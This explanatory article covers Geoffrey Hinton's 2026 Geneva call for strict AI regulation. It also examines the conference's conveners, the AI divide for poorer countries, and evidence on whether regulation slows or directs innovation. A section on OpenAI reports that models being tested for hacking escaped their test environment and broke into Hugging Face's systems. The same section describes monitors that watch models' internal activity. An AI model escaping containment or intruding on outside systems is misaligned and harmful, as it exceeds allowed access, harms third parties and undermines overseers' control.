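# Geoffrey Hinton's call for strict AI regulation at the 2026 Digital World Conference in Geneva

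## What did Geoffrey Hinton say in Geneva, and who is he?

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto and joint winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. His research on neural networks (computer systems that learn from examples) helped lay the foundations of modern artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023 he has been one of the best-known people warning that AI could escape human control. On Tuesday 21 April 2026, aged 78, he spoke by video link to the Digital World Conference in Geneva and called for strict regulation of AI.

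Hinton spoke at the end of a day-long programme at the Palais des Nations, the UN's seat in Geneva. The UN registration page, *2026 Digital World Conference (DWC)*, lists the theme as "Digital Technology for Social Development". The UN Research Institute for Social Development (UNRISD) and the World Digital Technology Academy, an international non-governmental organisation, convened the conference.

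### What he claimed

The fullest account is a report by the news agency AFP, which Digital Journal published as *Unregulated AI like speeding with no steering wheel* (2026). In it, Hinton sees a dire need for stronger AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that shape how people build and use AI. According to Hinton, opponents of regulation liken unregulated AI to an accelerator and regulation to a brake, so that every rule slows the car. He replied that "they want a very fast car with no steering wheel".

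In *Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer*, Elma Okic reports another part of the comparison for UN News. Hinton told the delegates that a driver without a brake is in trouble on a hill, "but you're in even more trouble if there's no steering wheel". His complaint was that the other side has mistaken the main purpose of regulation, though he did not deny that a brake is useful. He also said that huge investments were going into persuading the public that regulation is a brake. AFP gives no sum and no names.

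Hinton granted that AI can raise productivity in health care, where more care is always needed. In call centres, he said, AI already does the job as well as people and will soon do it better, and no amount of retraining will counter that. He said that if superintelligence arrives, meaning an AI that outperforms people at almost every intellectual task, it will be able to do any intellectual job and will be cheaper than people, even for jobs that do not exist yet.

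"We don't know whether we can co-exist with super intelligent AI," Hinton said, adding that people are building it anyway. He thought that people "still have a lot of control" and should use that control to build AI in a way that lets them survive and live in harmony with it. It troubled him that he could think of very few cases in which something far more intelligent leaves something far less intelligent free. He called the problem urgent and said that hardly anyone was putting resources into it. He estimated that "maybe one percent" of AI work goes into making the technology safe, but did not say whether he was counting money, researchers or papers.

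### How good the record is

These two reports are the record of what Hinton said. The United Nations event page has no recording or transcript, and searches naming the UN's video services, UN Web TV and UNifeed, found none. Reprints such as Tuoi Tre News' *Unregulated AI like speeding with no steering wheel* (2026) repeat AFP's text, so they don't independently confirm it. The steering wheel remark is the only one that appears in both reports. Those on persuasion, jobs, coexistence and the one per cent appear only in AFP's report, and the car going downhill appears only in Okic's.

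There is still good reason to trust AFP on the main points, because Hinton had said much the same two months earlier at a Canadian Senate committee hearing. The official transcript of the 26 February hearing, the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026), shows him urging senators not to believe technology lobbyists who say any regulation will stifle innovation. He also says of digital beings more intelligent than people, "We have no idea whether we can stay in control."

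Retellings of the Geneva talk contain some errors. Okic's opening sentence describes AI itself as a car with no steering wheel, but Hinton was describing *unregulated* AI, which he says opponents of regulation want. In his comparison, rules would give the car its steering. The same report's headline, about applying the brakes, is less accurate still, since his point was that regulation is not chiefly a brake. He has made the comparison more clearly elsewhere. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, in the newsletter mindrevolution, quotes him calling progress the accelerator and regulation the steering wheel.

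Another error is in Aesop Academy (2026), which attributes Hinton's line about brakes to Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton. It also says Bengio addressed delegates in Geneva. Okic attributes the words to Hinton and mentions Bengio only as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which was meeting in Madrid that week. The confusion may go back to January, when Bengio told Business Today (2026) at Davos that the builders of AI lack "the equivalent of a steering wheel or a brake".

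Aesop Academy also reports that Hinton called for binding international frameworks on the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Neither first-hand report contains such a call, and both contain almost nothing on what he wants governments to do. The demand to regulate "strictly" is AFP's paraphrase rather than a direct quotation, as are the words about governance frameworks and ethical safeguards. Neither account mentions a statute, licence, agency or treaty, or explains what strict regulation would involve.

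### The award and the Boltzmann machine

Hinton's appearance at a social-development conference was probably connected to a prize. On the day of the talk, the Salk Institute, a research centre in California, announced that he and its neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski had won the first Scientific Breakthrough Award of the World Digital Technology Academy, the conference's co-convener. According to the announcement, *Terrence Sejnowski wins inaugural World Digital Technology Academy Award* (2026), the awards programme dates from a UN summit in Doha in 2025. The announcement does not mention Geneva, and neither AFP nor UN News mentions a prize, so it is unconfirmed whether the Academy presented the award at the conference.

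The award is for the Boltzmann machine, which Hinton and Sejnowski invented with David Ackley in the 1980s. They started, as Fortune (2024) recounts, from a network that the physicist John Hopfield had described in 1982, which stores patterns and finds the closest match to a fragment of one. A Boltzmann machine consists of simple units that are either on (1) or off (0). Connections join the units in pairs, and each connection has an adjustable strength, its weight. Every overall pattern of ons and offs has an "energy". Leaving out a small term for each single unit, it is

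E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where sᵢ is the state of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs. Two units with a large positive weight between them lower the energy when both are on. The units flip at random, with odds that favour low energy, until the network visits each pattern with a probability proportional to e^(−E/T). The "temperature" T sets how much chance there is in the flipping. Physicists use the same formula for the molecules of a gas, and it carries the name of Ludwig Boltzmann.

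Some units are visible and hold data, such as the dots of an image. The rest are hidden, and can come to stand for regularities in the data that nobody has pointed out. To learn, the machine runs under two conditions: once with the data fixing the visible units, and once with every unit free. For each pair of units the learning rule compares how often both are on in the two runs, and shifts the weight in proportion to the difference:

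Δwᵢⱼ ∝ ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩ with data − ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩ running free

After many rounds, the machine produces patterns on its own that resemble the ones it learned from. Salk describes this as the first algorithm to solve the problem of learning in networks with several layers. The Boltzmann machine is a forerunner of ChatGPT but not a part of it. Today's large models learn by backpropagation instead, a method Hinton popularised with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams in 1986.

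In the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, which the Nobel organisation recorded on 6 December 2024, Hinton says that he and Sejnowski agreed in the 1980s to split the money if only one of them won a Nobel Prize for the Boltzmann machine. When Hinton won, Sejnowski declined his half, saying the prize also covered later work. They used the money to set up a prize for young researchers in Sejnowski's name.

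### From neural networks to warnings

Hinton received a doctorate in artificial intelligence from Edinburgh in 1978. According to the University of Edinburgh, he then worked at Sussex, University College London, San Diego, Carnegie Mellon and Toronto. He told the Canadian senators that AI had had two schools since the 1950s. One, modeled on logic, tried to get machines to reason by applying rules to symbols. The other, modeled on the brain, studied how the brain learns the strengths of the connections between its cells. Hinton belonged to the second school, which was unpopular for much of his career, and he remembers almost everybody in computer science dismissing neural networks as nonsense.

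A neural network is a web of simple units loosely based on brain cells. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it, giving some connections more weight than others, and passes on a result. Engineers write a program that feeds the network examples and adjusts the connection strengths after each error, rather than writing in the knowledge themselves. What the network learns is stored in those strengths. Hinton gave the Senate of Canada the example of a large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT. It learns by predicting the next word of a text. The model turns each word into thousands of features, which for "cat" include having whiskers and not being a manufactured object. It uses the interactions between the features of different words to predict the features of the next word, then guesses a word that fits.

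The approach prevailed, and Hinton's group in Toronto made breakthroughs in speech recognition and object classification, according to QEPrize's *Professor Geoffrey Hinton*. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the 2024 Nobel with Hopfield. He plays down his own part, and told Zhao (2025) that without him AI would have arrived a week or two later.

Hinton's worry about control also starts from the fact that networks learn instead of being programmed. He objects to calling them computer programs because people wrote only the learning procedure. The structure came from the data, and he says "we don't exactly know how it's going to work". Researchers use the term "alignment" for making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. A programmer can look for the faulty line in an ordinary program's code. With a trained network, Hinton argued in the Nobel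 interview, the means of control are closer to a parent's: reward, punishment and, above all, good example. He therefore thinks it is a bad idea to train chatbots on all available text, including the diaries of serial killers.

Hinton said in the same interview that he had always thought superintelligence was a long way off, and that he wishes he had thought about the consequences sooner. He changed his mind in 2023 for two reasons, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, an account of a lecture he gave in Toronto that October. One was the rapid advance of language models such as ChatGPT and Google's PaLM, which were frontier models at the time. The other was that digital systems can copy themselves and pool what they learn.

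He explains the pooling in a podcast interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. Many copies of one network run on different machines, and each processes different data. Each copy calculates how its connection strengths should change, and then all the copies apply the average of those changes, so each benefits from the data the others processed. In a network with a trillion connections, each exchange transfers roughly a trillion bits. People, by contrast, have to pass on most of what they know in sentences. This argument is about how fast such systems can learn, not what they would do with the knowledge.

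Hinton left Google in the same year. Fortune (2025) reports that he left because he found it hard to see how anyone could keep "bad actors" from using AI for bad things. AFP reports that he warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" when he left, but that phrase comes from the opening of a March 2023 open letter that Hinton did not sign. In the letter, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the largest models.

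Hinton's estimates of the danger have changed over time. "My guess is that they will take over," he said in the October 2023 lecture, adding that he hoped he was wrong. By December 2024 he was calling people crazy if they were sure of a takeover, and equally crazy if they were sure that all would be well. He gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would become smarter than people in between four and 19 years. In June 2025, according to Fortune, he saw a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI displacing and wiping out humans. These estimates aren't directly comparable, partly because AI systems could hold decisive control without killing everyone. His statement in Geneva that "we don't know" is closest to his position in December 2024.

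On the day his Nobel Prize was announced, Hinton said he felt no guilt about his work and would do the same again in the same circumstances, but worried that the overall result might be systems "more intelligent than us that eventually take control", according to a CNN report carried by Saudi Gazette (2024). Press accounts often say more broadly that he regrets his life's work.

Since April 2026 he has asked for more than the steering he called for in Geneva. In September he joined calls to slow AI down, while conceding that experts are only guessing at the odds of losing control, as Wood (2026) reported in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*. In his own comparison, that is a request for a brake. In October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. He also answered an attack on his predictions by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker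 Nvidia, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. By mid-November he was telling audiences that humanity could be "toast" if it cannot keep AI under control, according to Burne (2026) in *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*.

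## What was the conference for, and what does AI mean for poorer countries?

The Digital World Conference was a meeting about social policy. Okic gives its title as "AI for Social Development", but the registered title has "Digital Technology" in place of "AI". Participants examined AI's growing role in social protection (pensions, benefits and similar public support), labour markets, education and the move to green energy. UN News did not report superintelligence among the themes. The organisers complained that debates about AI focus more on technology and commerce than on social effects.

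Social protection is a good example of what they meant, because governments already use AI there. eTrade for all, a partnership led by the UN's trade body, explains that ministries can link their databases to enrol people faster, check eligibility and deliver services. AI can help with each of those steps. Social security offices also use it to answer clients, automate back-office work and detect fraud, according to the OECD's *AI and the future of social protection*, the outline of a conference session held three weeks before the Geneva meeting. A system that finds a widow who never claimed her pension can also stop somebody's payments by mistake. If officials can't explain the decision, that person has little basis for an appeal. Okic reports that the Geneva discussions focused on such risks: bias, opaque algorithms, and the concentration of data in a few very large companies.

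The United Nations event page lists the venue, Room XI of the Palais des Nations, but no programme or speakers. Attendees needed the organisers' approval. Neither convener appears to have published an outcome document, so it is unclear whether the delegates agreed with Hinton about strict regulation, or even discussed it.

### The two conveners

UNRISD is a small research institute within the UN system. The UN established it in 1963 to do policy-relevant research on the social side of development, and it has an independent board. In November 2024 it had nine employees, including a new director, Magdalena Sepúlveda Carmona. It receives no money from the UN's regular budget and relies on donations, mostly from governments.

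Those donations had become precarious. According to UNRISD's *Report of the Board* (2024), total income for 2023 and 2024 was about $7.3 million. About $2.9 million of that was for a social protection website that UNRISD hosts but does not control, and only $1.4 million came without a fixed purpose. The Swedish and Swiss development agencies had withdrawn their long-standing core support, so the institute drew about $1.3 million from its reserves and had roughly $205,000 left. The board wrote of a "crisis point". The report's list of donors for those two years includes neither an AI company nor the World Digital Technology Academy, but it ends well before the conference, so it doesn't show who paid for the event.

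By the time Hinton spoke, UNRISD's independence was also in question. In February 2026 UN officials presented a plan to make it an institute of the United Nations University as part of a wider reform called UN80, according to Global Issues' *UN unveils bold overhaul of strained humanitarian system* (2026). In September the General Assembly backed a parallel merger of two training bodies, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly backs creation of new UN learning institute under UN80 reforms* (2026). The UN does not appear to have announced a decision on UNRISD.

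AI is a fairly new subject for the institute. Its strategy for 2021 to 2025 had programmes on social policy, gender, alternative economies and climate justice, but none on AI. In an article for UN Today, UNRISD lists AI among the challenges it means to take up, and mentions misinformation and the manipulation of public trust. An institute of this size can bring people together and publish research, but it could not inspect a frontier model.

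It is unclear who founded or funds the other convener, the World Digital Technology Academy. Its announcements about UN events name its officers and partners but no founder or funder. Yale Li is its executive chairman. Its honorary chairman, Peter Major, was also vice-chair of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development in 2025. The commission met in Geneva in the same week as the conference. UNCTAD's *List of Participants* (2025) places Major in Hungary's delegation, as chair of the commission's working group on data governance.

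Hungary and the commission had worked with the Academy before, on a side event at a UN summit in September 2024. Their fellow organisers included Gambia and the Greater China branch of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The Academy's summary of the event, *Digital Identity in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), recommends independent oversight of AI and a role for developing countries in governing digital identity. It also recommends international standards for AI systems "through programs like" the Academy's own certification scheme, AI STR (safety, trust and responsibility).

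The Academy's partnership with UNRISD dates from at least 11 July 2025, when they held a Global Consultation on the Social Aspects of Digital Technologies and AI at the UN in Geneva. A press release by WDTA (2025) is mostly about a standard the Academy presented there, for testing the security of a single AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) while it is running. This was the fourth standard in the AI STR series. The first three covered generative AI applications, the testing of large language models, and the supply chains of those models. Pilot certifications had begun in finance and health care.

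Li compared the standards to a "safety belt" for AI agents. He also cited the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easy to change while it is young, but people can't see its effects until it is too entrenched to change. He proposed setting tests and certification before a technology becomes entrenched. This is a reasonable case for acting early, though the safety belt comparison leaves out control over AI's direction, which Hinton's steering wheel comparison includes.

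The Academy, one of Hinton's hosts, stood to gain from strict regulation. If governments made safety testing compulsory, companies would need standards to test against and someone to certify the results, and the Academy offers both. It had also just given Hinton a prize. None of this counts against his argument, which he had put to Canadian senators two months earlier.

### What the $4.8 trillion forecast means

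In her report on the conference, Okic sets Hinton's warning beside a forecast from UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), the UN body that works on trade and poorer countries. UNCTAD projects that the global AI market will grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033, about 25 times its starting size. The implied annual growth is

(4,800 ÷ 189)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 0.38

or 38 per cent a year for ten years. At that rate the market doubles roughly every 26 months.

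Forecasters usually arrive at such numbers by deciding which products count as AI, estimating what buyers spent on them in a base year, and applying a steady growth rate based on recent sales and expected demand. The total depends heavily on whether they include chips, data centres and rented computing. The growth rate matters even more because it compounds. If the market grew by 30 per cent a year instead of 38, it would reach about $2.6 trillion in 2033, and at 45 per cent it would reach $7.8 trillion. Nobody can predict ten years of growth in a new industry to within a few percentage points, so $4.8 trillion is best read as one scenario.

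Okic adds that the market would be larger than Japan's economy. The comparison conveys the scale, but the two figures measure different things. Gross domestic product counts only the value added at each stage of production, while a market total can count a chip twice, first when a data centre buys it and again in the price of the service that runs on it.

eTrade for all's *CSTD side event*, the announcement for a lunchtime panel on women and AI in the same building on the same day, put AI's potential contribution to the world economy at up to $20 trillion by 2030. UNCTAD's market forecast implies AI sales of only about $1.8 trillion in 2030. Both figures can be right, since UNCTAD's measures spending on AI and the other estimates what its use might add to output worldwide. But a speaker who wants a large number can choose the larger one, and neither shows how much of the money would reach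 poorer countries.

### Who has the computing power, data and skills

UNCTAD's acting head, Pedro Manuel Moreno, warned that week that only a few economies and firms have the capacity to build and shape AI. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the UN's telecommunication agency, ITU, said that adoption of generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) is growing nearly twice as fast in the industrialised countries of the Global North as in the Global South, which she called "a second great divergence".

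Without the underlying percentages, "twice as fast" can mean two things. It could refer to percentage points. If the share of people who use AI rises from 20 to 22 per cent in rich countries and from 10 to 11 per cent in poor ones, rich countries gain twice as many points, but use grows by a tenth in both groups. It could also mean that use in rich countries is growing at twice the percentage rate, in which case the South falls behind much faster. The gap in percentage points widens either way, so Bogdan-Martin's warning holds, but how serious it is depends on which she meant. Adoption is also a loose measure, because it can count someone who occasionally asks a chatbot a question the same as someone who uses AI all day at work.

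The evidence on who owns the means of making AI is stronger. At a UNCTAD conference in October 2025, ITU's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, said that Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's data capacity. UNCTAD's *From divides to dialogue* (2025), an account of that meeting, adds that fewer than a third of developing countries had a national AI strategy at the time and that 118 countries, most of them developing, were absent from international discussions of AI governance.

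Investment is just as lopsided. *People, Power, and AI*, a June 2026 paper by Claire Melamed and Paul Ladd, reports that AI took more than 60 per cent of the world's venture capital in 2025 and that three-quarters of the AI money went to firms in the United States. American AI firms therefore received at least 45 per cent of all venture capital. Three companies took about two-thirds of all spending on cloud computing, the rented computing power on which most AI services run. Melamed works for the United Nations Foundation, and Ladd, who was director of UNRISD until August 2024, works for the UN's economic commission for Europe. Their paper is probably the fullest statement of the conference's point of view.

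The two authors extend the idea of a digital divide beyond internet access to include computing power, data, influence over technical standards, the skill of public officials, and how well AI systems represent a country's languages. A model has less to learn from when a language has little digital text, so people who speak only that language tend to get a worse product for the same price.

Melamed and Ladd's main worry is dependence. A government without its own data centres rents computing from a foreign company and builds its tax office or clinics around that company's systems. Leaving becomes more expensive each year, so the provider can raise prices or change terms, and the provider's home government gains a means of political pressure. Melamed and Ladd argue that countries which adopt AI late may miss its benefits without escaping its harms, including its effects on jobs. They concede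 that the evidence on AI's effects is incomplete and that outcomes vary a great deal between countries. Their claims about concentration are based on measurements, but the lock-in they fear is mostly a forecast, though a plausible one.

### Whether cheap and open models close the gap

The best argument against this pessimism is that a country can use AI without being able to build it. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, but running a finished one takes far less. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, so anyone with a suitable machine can download them, run the model without paying the developer for each use, and train it further on local data. A small enough model will run offline on a laptop or phone. On this view, Africa's tiny share of data capacity matters less than it seems. In January 2026, the UN Development Programme's *Digital Development in 2026*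 said that small and open-source models had opened "new paths" to spreading and adopting AI.

Global Issues' *Inclusive Digital Transformation Will Pave Path for Prosperity, Bridge Divides* (2025) describes a conference at which practitioners from Africa and South Asia showed AI learning tools that work offline in remote villages. Others presented systems that use remote sensing to predict floods and droughts, so that smallholder farmers can prepare. UNCTAD mentions health diagnostics in Brazil and precision farming in some of the least developed countries. These cases show that AI can be useful without fast connections and large data centres. But practitioners chose them for display, so they are much weaker evidence than a trial measuring whether pupils learned more or farmers lost less of their harvest.

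Even when a model's weights are free, somebody still has to supply the electricity and devices, adapt the model to local needs, and check that its answers are safe to act on. At a meeting in June 2026, the president of the World Economic Forum described AI and the Global South as drivers of the next wave of innovation, but experts there told CNA that this would depend on stronger energy systems, investment and cooperation across borders (*AI, Global South driving next wave of innovation amid geopolitical tensions*, 2026). UNCTAD similarly says that in the least developed countries, gaps in skills, finance, regulation and institutions limit what people can do once they have an internet connection.

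Poor countries often can't borrow to fill those gaps. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in October, at the launch of the World Social Report, that nearly half of the world's poorest countries are in debt distress or at high risk of it. The report urges governments to expand affordable internet access, digital infrastructure and training, especially in disadvantaged communities, according to Global Issues' *AI, green energy and economic transitions risk leaving vulnerable communities behind* (2026). In the foreword to UN DESA's *World Social Report 2026* (2026), Guterres also calls for more development finance and for sharing technology with countries that lack it.

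UNCTAD has proposed that countries share the cost of infrastructure through a global digital facility modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory whose member states jointly pay for machines that few could afford alone. UNCTAD's head at the time, Rebeca Grynspan, accepted that it may be impossible to build AI infrastructure in every country, but thought that countries could share it. Unlike open models, such a facility would directly address the shortage of computing power. It is still a proposal, and its members would have to agree on who pays, who gets to use the machines and where to put them.

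Some researchers think access is the wrong focus. GETSPA, a research project on African social policy based at the University of Ghana, criticised the private-sector forum at the UN's 2025 social summit in Doha for concentrating on "AI skills" instead of on how firms' business decisions affect the chances of decent work. It also objected to pressure on governments to hand welfare payment systems to private providers, which it blames for turning social protection into a financial business. A village school benefits from having an offline tutor, but a free download doesn't change who sets the terms, which is GETSPA's concern. Open models can narrow the gap in use of AI fairly quickly, but they do much less to narrow the gap in ownership, so most of the profit and most decisions about what to build next would stay where they are now.

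### Where this leaves the call for regulation

Melamed and Ladd write that two stories dominate the discussion of AI at the UN. One is that AI is so dangerous that somebody must carefully control work on frontier models. The other is that AI is so promising that the priority is to remove barriers to its use in poorer countries. Hinton's talk fits the first story, and most of UNCTAD's work fits the second. Melamed and Ladd think both stories neglect the social effects already under way, and they complain that economic policy on AI deals almost entirely with hardware, especially data centres.

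Melamed and Ladd call for measures that do not appear in the reports of Hinton's talk, including taxes that capture some of the gains from AI, stronger social protection, lifelong training, finance for digital infrastructure, and cooperation between competition authorities. These measures concern who gets the money and who holds market power, and a government could adopt all of them without making a superintelligent system any safer. Requiring every frontier model to pass a safety test could likewise leave Africa's share of computing power unchanged. Melamed and Ladd explicitly set aside AI's risk to humanity as a whole, so their evidence neither supports nor weakens Hinton's warning about that risk.

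The two aims can also conflict. A developer can't recall the copies of a model once it has published the weights, so a government worried about dangerous uses might want to restrict publication. A broad restriction would close off the cheapest route to AI for countries that can't train their own models. Restricting only the most capable models would harm them less, since an offline tutor or a flood warning doesn't need the most powerful system. Poorer countries therefore have a large stake in where governments draw the line. UNCTAD found in 2025 that many of them were missing from such discussions, but they can raise the issue at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance, which Okic describes as bringing together all 193 member states.

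## Does regulating AI slow it down, or only direct it?

Most rules for AI would both slow its development and direct it, though some could do only one. Hinton was right that the opponents he described in Geneva consider only speed. But directing development often takes time, and evidence from other industries and from AI companies suggests that the slowdown can be large.

### What the car comparison leaves out

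Regulation can steer AI development without slowing it down. If a government bans toys that record children's voices, the engineers who made them can work just as fast on something else. Hinton says his opponents assume the car has only an accelerator and a brake, with no steering wheel. On that assumption, the only question is how much speed to give up.

On a real road the two controls depend on each other. To follow a bend of radius r at speed v, a car of mass m needs a sideways force of

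F = mv²/r

so doubling the speed takes four times the grip. Above a certain speed the tyres slide, and the driver has to brake before the wheel is any use. With AI, the limit is time. If testers need six months to find out what a model can do, and its developer replaces it every three months, the testers are always reporting on a model two generations old. Either they learn to test faster or the developer has to wait. Hinton's remark about going downhill without a brake, which Okic quotes, suggests that he accepts this.

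The comparison also has only one car, so it leaves out the race among several companies to build AI. Much of the dispute about regulation is about this race. Each company chooses what to train, so a government is closer to the traffic police than to a driver. A company that slows down as a precaution can lose its place to one that doesn't.

### How different rules act on pace and direction

Disclosure rules, which require developers to publish test results or report accidents, take up staff time but cause little delay. They affect the direction of AI development only if somebody acts on the information, for example if a hospital refuses to buy a model with a bad record.

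A test before release delays each model by the length of the test, unless the developer can run it alongside other work, and gives the developer a reason to build models that will pass. Officials can also slow a model's spread by holding up its release, without asking for any change to its design. For example, Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer.

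Whether regulation slows AI also depends on when the check happens. A company waiting for permission to release one model can go on training the next, so a rule about release may barely affect the pace of research. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. The eventual aim is a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in other safety-critical industries. A developer that could not make this argument would have to stop training, so the requirement could slow research itself.

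Liability, the duty to pay for harm, works through a developer's own calculations. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. It saves

0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million

in expected damages. A developer that must pay for the accident will buy the safeguard, while one that can leave the bill with the victims may not. Liability therefore directs money towards precautions without any official choosing them. It is weakest against the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns, and no court could compensate anyone for a loss of human control.

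Bans on particular uses come closest to directing AI without slowing it down. A ban on AI that scores citizens for obedience, for example, need not delay a medical model. Such bans work less well when the dangerous ability belongs to a general-purpose model, because engineers can use a model that finds software flaws to repair them, and criminals can use it to exploit them. A rule against having the ability at all could hold back the whole model.

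When budgets are fixed, required spending on safety moves people and computing power from capabilities work to safety research, so capabilities advance more slowly and safety research advances faster. The slowdown in capabilities is not always proportional to the resources moved, because some safety research also makes products better. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as alignment research and helped turn text predictors into usable chatbots.

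### What happened when governments regulated other industries

Two well-known studies find that regulation reduced innovation. The first, *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), examines a French labour law under which firms take on extra duties, such as running a works council, once they have 50 employees. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen reasoned that a firm with 49 employees has less to gain from a successful invention, because growth would trigger those duties. An early draft used data on more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, according to ITIF (2021), a technology-policy think tank.

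The three economists measured innovation by patents. The share of firms that innovated fell sharply just below the threshold, and firms there responded less when demand for their products rose, which would normally prompt more invention. Comparing firms on either side of the threshold is a strong design, since a firm with 45 employees and one with 55 are otherwise much alike. Aghion and colleagues then used a mathematical model to estimate the effect on the whole economy, and that step is less certain. The working-paper version put the loss at about 5.4 per cent of innovation, four-fifths of it because each firm innovated less, and valued the loss at 2.2 per cent of consumption. To judge the labour rules fully, one would also have to count what workers gained from them.

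The French rules also changed the direction of innovation. In a brief for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, the three economists explain that the rules discouraged only small improvements. A firm that expects extra costs once it crosses the threshold has little reason to grow just past it, so if it innovates at all, it tries for something big. The rules also shifted invention towards machines that replace workers, which legislators who wanted to protect employees presumably did not intend.

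The second study concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. The law required developers to ask people's permission before using their data for purposes such as targeted advertising, and to let them see, correct and erase it. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the arrival of new ones fell by about half (47.2 per cent, according to ITIF, 2022).

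They then modelled the app market in the long run with and without the law, and found that consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, was about a third lower with it. The loss could be so large partly because nobody knows in advance which app will succeed, so halving the number of attempts removes future hits along with the failures. NBER, the American research organisation that issued the paper, reports in its summary, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, that the surviving apps did become less intrusive. The law therefore redirected the industry as intended but also slowed it. The surplus figure leaves out any value users placed on the added privacy.

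A serious objection to the estimate of exits is that Google was removing low-quality apps from its store in the same period. Without more data from the company, it is very hard to tell how many apps disappeared because of the law. The clean-up explains the fall in new apps less directly, though stricter admission to the store could also have contributed. The GDPR probably deterred some developers, but "a third" is better read as an upper estimate.

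Environmental rules are the usual example of regulation directing innovation rather than slowing it. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by about 90 per cent within a few years, before they had a proven way to do it. Most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. Regulators and Congress postponed the final limits several times, so the law redirected engineering, but not on its original timetable. The case has no comparison group, so it doesn't show what else engineers might have invented without the law.

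Carmakers knew what they had to achieve, because an inspector could measure the grams of pollutant per mile. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for alignment. A law that simply demanded a "safe" superintelligence would give engineers a much vaguer target, and a developer could satisfy a poor test without making its model safer. The French and GDPR results apply best to small companies that build products on top of AI models, which resemble app developers and growing manufacturers. They are weaker evidence about frontier models, which only a handful of very rich companies can train. Patent and app counts also omit the harm that rules prevent, and preventing harm is the main reason to regulate AI.

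### What stricter safety requirements did at OpenAI

Most AI laws are too recent for studies of this kind, which need data from well before and well after a rule takes effect. The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which tightened its own requirements in 2026 and described the effects.

In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, at which a model can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems by itself. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned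 run on hold. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Some of the slowdown will continue. Detectors now check a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If staff can't rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing that it covers. If total computing power were fixed and all the work needed monitoring, the company could do about 83 per cent as much as before (1 ÷ 1.2). If only half the original work needed monitoring, it could do about 91 per cent. The company has not disclosed what share of its work is monitored, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

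The requirements also changed the order of work. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into the new secure environments first, while many other Astra workloads stayed paused. In late September it paused training its most advanced models and then held back a finished one, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but that the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar". On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for every stage from training to release, including sealed-off research environments and close monitoring of the models the company's own staff use.

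No law imposed these requirements, but the episode is still evidence of how much safety work can delay a developer, whether or not a government requires it. A company can also have commercial reasons to present a delay as caution, although OpenAI had disclosed embarrassing incidents to explain this one. Opponents of regulation are right that serious safety requirements can slow a frontier developer by weeks or months, but OpenAI judged that the work was worth the time. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing should mean giving a company "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On that view, the length of the delay depends on how quickly the developer can solve the problem, so better safety research would shorten it.

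### The case against regulation, and the replies

Opponents of regulation have good arguments, whoever pays to spread them. The simplest is that compliance is a heavier burden for small firms. Much of the cost is the same for every company, because each needs lawyers, documents and tests. A $1 million compliance programme takes 10% of revenue at a firm with sales of $10 million, but only 0.01% at one with sales of $10 billion. If the GDPR study is even partly right, this cost will deter some founders from starting a company.

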